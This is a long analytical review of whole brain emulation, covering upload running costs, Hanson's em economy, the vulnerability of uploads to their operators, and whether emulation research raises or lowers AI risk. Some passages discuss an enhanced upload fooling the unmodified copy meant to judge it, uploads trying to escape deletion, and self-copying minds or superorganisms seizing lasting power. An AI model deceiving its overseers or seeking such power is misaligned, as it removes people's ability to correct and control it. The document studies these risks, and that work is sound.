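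A loss of power would stop a running upload but needn't destroy it, because a backup on disk can survive without electricity. The person would be safe as long as someone eventually restored power and restarted the program. War is more dangerous because it could destroy several data centres and kill the people who know how to run them. Copies in different countries offer some protection, unless they all depend on the same company for money or repairs. Sandberg and Armstrong add that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists.

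An upload might last an extremely long time, but physics probably prevents it from lasting for ever. Nothing travels faster than light, so people could spread copies only through a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. That is far more room than logarithmic growth needs, but the universe's accelerating expansion will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach and leave a limited supply of matter for new copies. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that a limited number of copies eventually fails, and they warn that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information.

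### Paying to keep running

Running an upload at the estimated $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year. To pay for that indefinitely, a person would need $17.5 billion in investments that earned 2 percent above inflation. Storing one copy would cost much less, about $480,000 a year, since the model behind the hourly estimate takes up about two petabytes and cloud storage typically costs $20 per terabyte a month.

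| Arrangement | Cost per calendar year | Time the upload experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the time | $350 million | 1 year |
| Running one hour a day | $15 million | 15 days |
| Stored only | $480,000 | None |

Running for an hour a day would make the money last longer but wouldn't give the upload more time to experience. It would take 24 calendar years to experience one year, and wars and software faults could happen at any point in that period. With a common-mode risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the upload would have an even chance of lasting 6,900 calendar years, but it would experience only about 290 years in that time.

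Cheaper computers would help more. The price of running an upload would have to halve nearly 13 times to reach $50,000 a year, which would take about 26 years if it halved every two years. Running the upload more slowly would save less than it might seem to, because today's processors must hold the whole brain model in memory at any speed. To save more, engineers would have to redesign the system so that most of the model could be kept in cheaper storage.

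Engineers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. The network could predict the next few seconds of a person's behaviour well, but no one knows whether it would still think like that person after several years. Training it might require running the full emulation for years first. The result could also be a simulation instead of an emulation, which would weaken the case for thinking it was conscious.

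Most people couldn't pay these costs from savings, and at today's prices an upload couldn't earn enough to cover them. A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, or 0.5 percent of the hourly cost of running an upload.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) imagines a future in which uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), are cheap to run. An employer could train one em to do a job and then make a million copies. Hanson argues that when employers can add workers this easily, competition drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em.

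He explained the calculation to Gizmodo. The wage for a job would fall to roughly

wage = h + T/n + p

where h is the cost of the em's hardware, T is the cost of training one em, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training cost $1 million and the employer made a million copies, training would add only one dollar to the cost of each. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among ems made from 1,000 scanned people.

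These low wages would not necessarily make ems miserable. Hanson expects them to work perhaps 12 hours a day, but they needn't feel hungry or ill, and could spend their free time in luxurious virtual worlds. But an em with no savings would have to keep working to pay for its existence. *The Age of Em* also suggests that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of experienced time, so an accident would erase very little of their lives.

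Most ems in Hanson's scenario would not live long. Employers would create copies, which he calls spurs, to do a task for a few hours and then end or retire. He thinks an em would regard the end of a spur as losing some memories, not as death. Whether the em would be right depends on how the dispute over branching is resolved. If each copy becomes a separate person, Hanson's economy would create and end enormous numbers of people every day.

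Even the ems that continued would eventually have trouble finding work. Hanson thinks minds become less flexible as they gain experience, so after a few centuries of subjective time an em could no longer compete with younger ones. On the website of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimated that a useful career would last perhaps one century. Older ems could retire cheaply by running very slowly, but they would then face more upheaval in each year they experienced.

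Hanson roughly estimates that the em era might last only a year or two of calendar time. A typical em, running 1,000 times faster than a human, would experience that as one or two thousand years. A retiree running at human speed would experience only a year or two before society changed again, perhaps in a way that left no one willing to run old ems. Hanson therefore expects the instability of em civilisation to limit how long retirees last.

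His forecast depends on uploads becoming cheap while employers still need human minds. He expected other forms of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when the first uploads arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so cheaper software may already do most of the jobs the first uploads hoped would support them.

### Who controls the machine?

An upload would depend completely on whoever ran its computer. An operator could delete it, pause it, edit its memories or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares this dependence to a small child's, except that the upload would have an adult's mind and might never outgrow its dependence. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something that only the other can provide and is free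 to withhold.

An upload would always need electricity and a computer, but it would be less vulnerable if it could choose between several independent operators, or if the law limited what each could do. Chomanski illustrates the second point with a thought experiment in which a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but will implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at any time. The person receiving the offer may accept it if Balthasar and everyone else always act justly, but should refuse if people are cruel. Chomanski concludes that the ethics of creating emulations depends largely on what prevents others from abusing them, and he favours competing institutions over a single central authority.

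He also notes that adults often choose to be vulnerable, as passengers do when they board a plane, whereas nobody can ask an emulation for permission before creating it. Someone who uploads voluntarily accepts the risk for themselves only if the upload is the same person; otherwise, they accept it on someone else's behalf. Unlike a passenger, who expects to get off the plane, even a willing upload might have no way to leave its operator.

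Spreading backups among several operators would reduce the danger of deletion but increase the danger of theft. If each of ten operators had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a copy each year, the chance of at least one leak within a century would be 63 percent. Encryption could protect stored copies, but losing the key would make all of them unreadable. According to Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), computer security could determine whether publishing emulation technology makes it safer or more dangerous.

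A thief might want a copy for its labour. In his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that high wages would make this more tempting. If an em cost $10 a year to run and a free one earned $100, a criminal could make $90 a year by secretly copying someone and forcing the copy to work. Governments would find it hard to stop this without inspecting every object that might contain a computer. Hanson thinks low wages would protect ems better, because enslaving a worker who earned barely more than their upkeep would bring little profit.

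The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), was much less reassured, arguing that employers would choose the most docile people to copy. They would then threaten a few dozen copies to find out how much work each could do, and could demand the same output from all the others and punish any that fell short. This challenges Hanson's argument, because an owner who can use threats may get more work from an em than it would do for a wage. Owning ems could also be profitable on Hanson's own figures. If wages were four times the cost of running an em, an owner who paid no wages could keep three-quarters of what a free em would earn.

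Uploads would need legal protection against such treatment, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people would have no legal rights by default. In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) considers the upload's status the main legal question. If the law treated the upload as property, whoever owned the computer or the brain scan might claim to own the person too. If the law treated it as the original person, the upload could keep its money and sign a contract with an operator.

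In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg asks whether each copy should receive an equal share of the original's property, and how to prevent someone from winning an election by copying themselves. He also asks about inactive backups. If the law treated every backup as a person, deleting an old one might count as killing. But an upload that saved a complete two-petabyte copy every five minutes would make 288 a day, and storing one day's copies would cost about $138 million a year. So the law would probably have to let people delete their old backups but stop operators from deleting the last one.

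Sandberg also raised with Gizmodo the question of whether an upload has a right to run at normal human speed. An operator who couldn't legally delete a customer might still pause them indefinitely to save money. The upload wouldn't feel the pause, but if nobody ever restarted the program, the effect would be the same as death.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for digital minds, including the ability to refuse tasks for good reasons and to say that they want to leave their situation. It also suggests banning attempts to simulate a living person without their consent. That wording might not protect someone whose brain was in storage, because the law would already consider them dead.

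## Would an uploaded human be a safe form of advanced AI?

An upload would depend on whoever ran its computer, but other people might also have reason to fear the upload. An upload that could do any mental work a human can would be a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its owners could copy it, speed it up or try to make it more intelligent. Some people who worry about AGI still hope for uploads because they expect an uploaded human to be safer than a machine built and trained from scratch.

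The worry is that an AI system will pursue goals its makers never intended. Alignment is the task of preventing this. Developers can reward a system for behaving well during training, but it may learn a goal that only resembles the one they wanted. The difference may not show until the system has enough power to act on that goal.

### The case for trusting an upload

An accurate upload would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them or teach them to it. If a woman loves her children and hates cruelty, her upload should too, even if nobody can define cruelty precisely. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford made this argument at a meeting in Berkeley. A working group there thought emulation could produce beings with superhuman abilities that were "aligned by default".

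An upload would also have a history, and people who had known the woman for decades could describe how she handled money, anger and authority. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, called uploads "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a post to the ExI mailing list, similarly described human motivation as "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

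If people could trust one upload, they might use many copies of it for work they wouldn't trust to an AI. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader had uploads that ran 1,000 times faster than people, the uploads would experience those four years as 4,000 years, which they could use to design careful safety measures. That speed is far beyond current hardware, because the processors would have to finish each step in a ten-millionth of a second, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Copies running at normal speed would avoid this limit, but at the estimated price a thousand of them would cost $350 billion a year.

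Supporters also hope that uploads can be made more intelligent without losing their values. *Biological superintelligence*, an online post that presents such minds as a solution to AI safety, suggests adding neurons to an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, reporting in 2025 only that some people expect a brain-like architecture to make AI easier to align.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a difficulty with each supposed safety advantage of emulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, he noted that people understand human minds better than artificial ones but know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. He also considered that emulations might bring change more slowly, which would leave more time to respond but make it more likely that several rival powers would emerge. Emulations might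 inherit human values, but he pointed out that humans are often not very nice. He still thought emulation would probably reduce the danger from the first arrival of machine intelligence.

### What "safe" could mean

Some disagreements about uploads come from using the word "safe" in different ways.

| Meaning of "safe" | What the upload would have to do | What the person's past can show |
|---|---|---|
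| Friendly to its former self | Protect the person it came from | How the person looks after their own interests |
| Humanly decent | Treat others as well as a good person does | Decades of ordinary behaviour |
| Safe with great power | Go on treating others well when nobody could stop it | Little, unless the person has held such power |

An upload can most easily be expected to be friendly to the person it was copied from, but that would protect almost nobody. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online discussion, includes the claim that some people's uploads would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them in nearly all circumstances. It also includes a warning that an upload would drift from its original over time and would have to keep studying that person to understand their goals. If the scan destroys the original, there is no one left for the upload to serve,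 and it would be looking after itself.

Whether an upload would be decent depends on who is uploaded. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans, or even with each other, because humans are not aligned with one another. A perfect emulation of a cruel person would be cruel. Each upload would have human values by construction, but only those of one particular human.

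A decent person might be unsafe with great power. Most people have to behave reasonably well because they need other people's help and can be punished if they do harm. An upload that could copy itself might need no allies, since its copies could do the work of an entire government. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* notes that power has tended to corrupt humans. Old age has also limited how long any tyrant could rule, and indefinite life would remove that limit.

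No human character has been tested under the conditions an upload might face. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a friend's ten-second delay in answering a question would feel like nearly three hours. The upload might come to rely for company on its own copies, which would share most of its opinions. Even 60 years of being modest and sociable would be weak evidence of whether someone would respond well to this.

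### When the emulation is slightly wrong

An upload might be accurate enough to do a job but not accurate enough to keep the person's values. Bostrom raised this possibility, and it is realistic because some people with injuries to the front of the brain still do well on intelligence tests but become impulsive or callous. An upload with a similar fault could pass an exam in law or engineering, and its owners might not discover the change until they had given it responsibility.

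The functional rules are a likely source of such faults, since a slightly wrong learning rule could gradually make an upload less kind. Builders who lacked the correct rules might use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting artificial parts until the upload performed well. But training something to be useful is easier than making it think as a particular person did. Such an upload might resemble the person for half a minute, then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules changed it. The builders would again have a trained system whose values they couldn't be sure of.

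Small errors in an emulation would not necessarily be disastrous. Illness, alcohol and medication alter people's brains every day, and most of those people don't become dangerous. But an emulation could have faults that no living brain has had, so experience with patients might not show which errors are harmless.

### Copies that act as one

Even accurate uploads could become dangerous if their owners chose which ones to copy. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

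Shulman notes that people work much better at some times than at others. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and fully focused, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when it finished. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that feared deletion would want to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept being deleted.

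The gains from experiments could be larger still. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The employer would use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest.

Shulman gives several reasons why an emulation might agree to this. One that shared Parfit's view of survival might not mind being deleted if a recent copy carried on. Another might think of itself as a soldier dying for her country. Even someone who cared only about her own successors would want them to care about each other, because she would value them all equally. Employers could look for people who already held such views, then strengthen those views through training.

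Like Hanson, Shulman expects competition to push wages down to the cost of running an emulation. A superorganism with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid other emulations for computers, until self-concerned workers couldn't afford to exist. Countries that banned superorganisms might fall behind those that allowed them. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population. Individuals who feared death would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might think the victory worthwhile, because it could replace its lost members as soon as it had built enough hardware.

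Superorganisms could also keep the same values for a very long time. A government could use billions of copies of one loyal emulation as its soldiers, police and officials, and replace each copy before its experiences changed its opinions. It could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman says a government could use this power to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could also use it to create a permanent totalitarian state. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* likewise argues that whole brain emulation could preserve entire human minds, and that extremely stable institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values.

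The same methods might help rival countries trust each other. Shulman proposes that each country contribute copies to joint inspection teams to look for treaty violations. The countries would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so the inspectors could search secret facilities without remembering what they had seen. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger that a single power with bad values would take over.

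*Shulman On Superorgs*, by Hanson, describes Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for a view held at its publisher, the Singularity Institute, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. The paper's economic argument depends on emulations doing most of the world's work. If other AI does that work more cheaply, few employers will have a reason to breed uploads for productivity. But the political argument would still apply, because a ruler might pay a great deal for officials who never changed sides.

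Selection could favour ambition as well as obedience. If 1 percent of uploads wanted more copies of themselves, and each left 10 percent more successors than other uploads did in every round of copying, they would become the majority after 49 rounds, even if no upload changed its mind. Avramidou uses evolutionary theory to argue similarly that the values of emulations could drift, but adds that people can influence the outcome by shaping the environment. They might, for example, limit copying or reward uploads that cooperate with humans.

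### Making an upload more intelligent

An upload that only matched its original could not do everything people want from advanced AI, so its owners would be tempted to improve it. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part can affect many others. She thinks uploads could enhance their own thinking in principle, but warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". A reader in *Superintelligence 14*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, objects that new abilities could destabilise the mental processes that keep a person's behaviour under control.

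Supporters can reply that engineers should make small changes and test each one. This would catch many mistakes, but undetected ones could accumulate. If each change had a 1 percent chance of damaging the upload's values in a way the tests missed, the chance of completing 100 changes without such damage would be only 37 percent. Testers could keep an unmodified copy of the person and ask it to judge each new version. This would help them notice gradual change, but the copy would eventually have to judge a mind much more intelligent than its own, and that mind might fool it.

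Deciding which changes in values counted as damage would also be difficult. People often change their values as they learn, and many are glad they did. An enhanced upload might abandon an old prejudice because it understood the world better. It might also decide that ordinary people's lives mattered less than it used to think, and give equally sophisticated reasons. The unmodified copy might object to both changes.

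### Eckersley and Sandberg on the wider risks

The danger from uploads depends on the conditions when they arrive as well as on their character. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems leading up to emulation. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first uploads needed a large share of the available hardware, there could be only a few of them, and governments would have time to respond. If computers were already fast and plentiful, a single successful upload could quickly lead to an enormous population of copies.

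Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. This would increase the number of emulations at the start, probably because many people's scans would be waiting when someone learned how to run them. One person's copies would then be less likely to dominate.

An upload's safety would also depend on computer security. Without good security, someone could steal even a kind and carefully chosen upload and put it to work. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, an upload or its backers could take over other people's machines and make copies without paying for them, which could destabilise relations between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software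 because they find some reason to think good security is possible.

### Choosing and checking uploads

Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care. Selectors could look for people who had held power and given it up willingly, which would be better evidence that they could be trusted with it than good behaviour in ordinary life. But a company that sells survival has a different reason to choose its customers. Nectome's customers, for example, would not have to show that they could be trusted with power.

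Uploads could be tested much more thoroughly than people. Testers could offer an upload a fake bribe, record its response, return it to its saved state and try again with a larger one. The upload would remember none of the earlier attempts, so the testers could keep improving the deception until it seemed real. But 10,000 tests without a failure would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,300. If a million copies each faced one similar temptation, as many as 300 might give in. Tests also can't fully reproduce the experience of having power that nobody can take away.

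Such tests might seriously mistreat the upload. If it is conscious, it will experience each threat or betrayal as real. If every copy is a separate person, deleting the copies afterwards will kill thousands of people. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent developers from using uploads this way.

Another safeguard is to divide power among uploads of different people. Suppose each of five uploads has a 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt. If these risks are independent and the group decides by majority vote, the chance of a corrupt majority is under 1 percent. Five copies of one person would offer much less protection, because whatever corrupted one would probably corrupt them all. Uploads of different people might also share a weakness if one company chose them for loyalty or ran them on the same faulty software.

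Operators could also start uploads on modest tasks at human speed and give them more responsibility only as they earned trust, as most institutions do with new employees. This would be harder to maintain in an arms race, when operators would be under pressure to skip steps. A copied or enhanced upload would also not be quite the same as the one that had earned the trust.

### Would a trained AI be easier to trust?

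These safeguards would work for other kinds of AI too, so the case for uploads depends on what they offer that a trained AI doesn't. An upload's inner states would not clearly be easier to read. Its operators could record the state of every simulated neuron, which is impossible in a living person, but nobody knows how to find a secret plan in the activity of 86 billion neurons. Developers can also record every number inside a trained AI. They have found patterns in language models that correspond to particular concepts, and can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They can't yet reliably detect every hidden intention, but they can test their methods on working systems, which isn't possible with uploads because none exist.

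A trained AI would also be easier to test. Developers can copy and reset it as they could an upload, but at a much lower cost. At $40,000 an hour, 10,000 one-hour tests of an upload would cost $400 million. Testing a trained AI may raise moral questions too if it is conscious, but there is less reason to think it is conscious than to think an accurate emulation of a human brain would be.

The main advantage of an upload is that people would have better evidence about its values than about a language model's. A language model trained on human writing can describe kindness in detail, but that doesn't show that it cares about being kind. People have much better reason to believe that a woman who spent decades looking after others cared about them. That evidence applies to her upload only if the emulation is accurate, and it weakens each time someone speeds the upload up, selects among its copies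 or edits its brain. An upload would therefore be easiest to trust as a single, unmodified copy running at human speed, but such a copy could do little that the woman could not have done herself.

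## Does research on brain emulation lower or raise the risk from AI?

Even if an uploaded human would be safer than other kinds of AI, the research needed to produce one could make the world less safe. Scientists would learn a great deal about how brains think before anyone completed an upload, and AI developers could use that knowledge. An upload could help people prepare for AGI only if it arrived first, or if governments halted AI development long enough for someone to build one.

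### The case for going faster

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes three ways early uploads could reduce the risk from AI. ("Connectomics" means mapping connectomes, and "x-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Uploads could work on the alignment problem. They could do the jobs that employers would otherwise give to AGI, which would make a ban on AGI less costly and easier to maintain. Engineers might develop an upload into a superintelligence that kept its human values.

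These benefits have led some people to propose a crash programme. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan for one at a Foresight Institute workshop. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, the host called the plan "huge if true". They also discussed whether the molecular barcodes that help software trace neurons might delay it.

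Bostrom was more doubtful in *Superintelligence*. He worried that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. Researchers could build it once they understood a few useful mechanisms, well before they could copy a whole brain. It might not have human values, and its makers might not understand it well enough to control it.

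Bostrom also pointed out that people who survived the arrival of uploads would still have to survive the arrival of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI alone carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If uploads came first, carried a 10 percent risk of their own and reduced the later risk from AI to 12 percent, the total risk would be about 21 percent, slightly higher than with AI alone. Speeding up emulation therefore makes most sense to someone who is very pessimistic about how people would handle AI without uploads and isn't very worried about neuromorphic AI.

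### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen turns the worry about spillover into a general case against the field in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers will be able to make partial brain emulations long before they can emulate a whole human brain.
2. Some of these partial emulations, or the methods for making them, would help developers build more powerful AI.
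3. AI developers would obtain and use them.
4. The safety benefit comes only from a complete emulation that is accurately human, and most projects would stop short of that.
5. So research aimed at whole brain emulation does more harm than good by default.

The first step depends on how science usually progresses. Researchers can study small brains before large ones, and fast electrical signals before the slow molecular changes involved in learning. Benson-Tilsen considers it very unlikely, though possible in theory, that a project would spend 95 percent of its time building a scanner and then get all its data at once. He counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation because, although it couldn't think or speak, it might contain part of what makes brains intelligent.

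The fourth step makes the harm more likely than the benefit. Because partial emulations come first, even a successful project does the harm before it delivers the benefit. If a project has a 5 percent chance of full success, the benefit must be at least 20 times the harm for the project to be worthwhile. Benson-Tilsen thinks the benefit would be very large, because an uploaded person would have a good chance of ending the danger from unaligned AI, but he also expects most projects to get stuck partway.

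Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to get the benefit of emulation research without the harm. A single project could work in secret until it finished, but it would need many people for many years, and some would probably take what they knew elsewhere. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but a team that could copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex first, and other people could train that piece to do useful work. A team could also leave out the slow changes through which neurons learn. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for a minute, and he thinks it would be about as useful as a modern language model.

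Sandberg and Bostrom claim that uploading needs little theory of how the brain thinks. If they are right, the first two steps would be weaker, because researchers would learn little theory to pass on. But Zanichelli and colleagues plan to go beyond pure copying by learning general rules from small animals, and AI developers could use such rules.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

If the builders of an upload filled gaps in it with machine learning, it might drift away from the original person. Benson-Tilsen, who cites two 2024 fruit fly models with some parameters set by training, adds that the builders would have created a way to keep producing better AI. They would have combined some of the brain's methods with artificial ones and shown other developers that the combination worked.

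He expects such training to improve abilities much faster than accuracy, because a test can show immediately whether a system solved a problem, but not whether it solved it as a particular person would have. Builders could instead train the missing parts to match recordings from real neurons, which would reward accuracy rather than usefulness. This would help, but the recordings would cover only a short period, and many learning rules might fit them equally well.

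The objection therefore gets stronger as scanning gets harder. Engineers would have few gaps to fill if a scan recorded nearly everything that mattered, but if it missed the functional rules, they would have to either wait for better neuroscience or accept a more capable but less human system. A company under pressure to show results would be tempted to accept such a system.

### Who is paying for brain algorithms?

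Investors are already putting much more money into brain-inspired AI than into emulation start-ups. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the round valued Flourish at $2.5 billion and that about a fifth of the money came from Bezos. Flourish wants to build AI models that use much less power than large language models. According to Benson-Tilsen, a Flourish neuroscientist said the company would collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

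The Astera Institute plans something similar over a longer period. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) then announced more than $1 billion over a decade for brain-inspired AGI. The two sums may overlap. Tsao's group will work closely with George's AI researchers, and Astera plans to publish its work openly.

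A smaller company, The Biological Computing Co., sends information into living neurons in a dish and makes mathematical models of their responses for use in AI. It raised $25 million, according to Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026).

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the startup, Eon Systems, planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. Eon's seed round was $3.5 million, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, so the company would need far more money to attempt a mouse emulation.

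These investments support Benson-Tilsen's claim that developers want the brain's algorithms, but they don't show that the algorithms will work. They also complicate his conclusion, because he accepts that an emulation project could add little further danger and might be worth attempting if Flourish or a similar group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms.

McCaleb cites safety as one reason for the work. He writes that existing AI systems have unsolved alignment problems, and that brain-inspired systems could be more naturally aligned with how people think and perceive. Benson-Tilsen's argument is a reason to doubt this, because a system could copy how people learn without copying what makes them kind.

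### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes thinks researchers can study what makes people kind without revealing much about what makes them intelligent. He divides the brain into two broad systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns about the world using a fairly uniform method. The other, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the core of our innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. Developers trying to make AI more capable would be most interested in the first system, while alignment researchers would want to understand the second.

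In his comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand specialised groups of neurons. Researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so characterising 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

Byrnes expects a whole-brain map to reveal little new about how the cortex learns. Because the cortex repeats similar circuits, researchers can study them in small samples, and thousands of studies already have. A snapshot of the wiring might show what an animal knows, but he is more worried about researchers discovering how the animal figures out new things. He also doubts that anyone could run a useful copy of the cortex without understanding it. He says the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual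 transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time, although it can easily run a program that reproduces the game's logic.

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Byrnes accepts that a project to build a true human emulation would probably produce dangerous knowledge along the way, and Benson-Tilsen says his argument isn't mainly about projects that only map connections. The research Byrnes prefers would not produce an upload, because a connectome lacks the functional rules.

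Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree more about how much risk to accept for alignment research. Benson-Tilsen wants to delay AGI for as long as possible. He notes that earlier researchers also promised a large gain in safety for a small speed-up, with bad results, and that funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would turn out badly. He compares funders to used-car buyers who know there is a good deal somewhere on the lot but can't identify it. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all. He thinks a permanent ban on basic AI research is extremely unlikely, so people will eventually need to know how to align a superintelligence.

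Byrnes's distinction between the two systems is useful for choosing projects. A team could map the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many innate drives originate, and leave out the cortex. But his reassurance about the cortex applies only to wiring maps, not to research on how neurons learn, which uploading also requires.

### Would the spillover matter?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that estimated the cost of running an upload, tries to measure the spillover. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* gives the author's username as djbinder. Judging by the name, this may be Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, profiled in MATS's *Damon Binder*. The memo's author discloses having written it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and says that the ideas are the author's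 own and the main text had extensive human editing, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices.

The spillover estimate comes from one of those appendices. It is based on the assumptions that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress and that a $100 million investment in emulation equals about 7 percent of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21 percent of a year, so the investment would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. Less favourable assumptions give about four days.

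The 3 percent figure is a judgement based partly on history. The appendix lists 20 major advances in AI and classifies two as strongly influenced by neuroscience (the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images). Five had a weak connection and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Another argument in the appendix is that AI companies would spend far more on neuroscience if it were much more useful. Flourish's $500 million is a large sum for neuroscience, but it is at most about half a percent of the world's yearly spending on AI research, which the appendix puts at $100 billion to $200 billion.

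Benson-Tilsen has a reasonable reply to the historical evidence. He says little has passed from neuroscience to AI because brain emulation is hard and hasn't progressed much, so he would expect a poor record so far. His warning is about projects that get much closer to success.

The 0.8 days is an average, and the harm might come from a small chance of a very large acceleration, with no acceleration at all the most likely outcome. In one scenario in the memo, neuroscience has a 20 percent chance per decade of producing a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. A $100 million investment would be about 0.7 percent of a decade's relevant spending. If its chance of producing the breakthrough were proportional, that chance would be about 1 in 750, and the average acceleration would be two and a half days.

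### Before AGI or after it?

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Schons, by contrast, puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. His forecast already allows for help from AI. He thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps but not the whole process, because many steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

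If AGI arrived before brain emulation, it could do much of the remaining work, such as tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing better software, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to absorb chemicals. The memo divides the remaining time into three steps, most of which would have to happen in order.

| Step after AGI | Estimated time | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
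| Work out the functional rules | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory take 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each failure means scanning and modelling again |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author calls a total of about six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is more realistic. The fastest schedule would need about $10 billion of equipment.

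Even that may be too optimistic for an upload that people plan to trust with important work, since errors in its learning rules might take years to show. The memo estimates that current hardware could run an upload at up to about five times human speed, so observing five years of its life would take at least another year.

The first uploads would also be few. The memo estimates that the world will have processors equivalent to 40 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of them could run about 20 uploads, or thousands of copies of an AI model. People would therefore have to want something from those 20 uploads that they couldn't get from AI or living humans.

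### The value of arriving sooner during a pause

Because AGI would probably do most jobs more cheaply than an upload, the memo's author sees a promising use for early uploads only if governments agree to a worldwide moratorium on further AI development that lasts until uploads are ready. Funding emulation now could then help by making them ready slightly sooner.

The memo models this with a constant chance h per month that the moratorium collapses. The probability that it lasts T months is e^(−hT). Suppose uploads take T months to build with the extra funding and T + Δ months without it. The funding makes a difference only if the moratorium survives for T months and then collapses during the next Δ, which has the probability

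V = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

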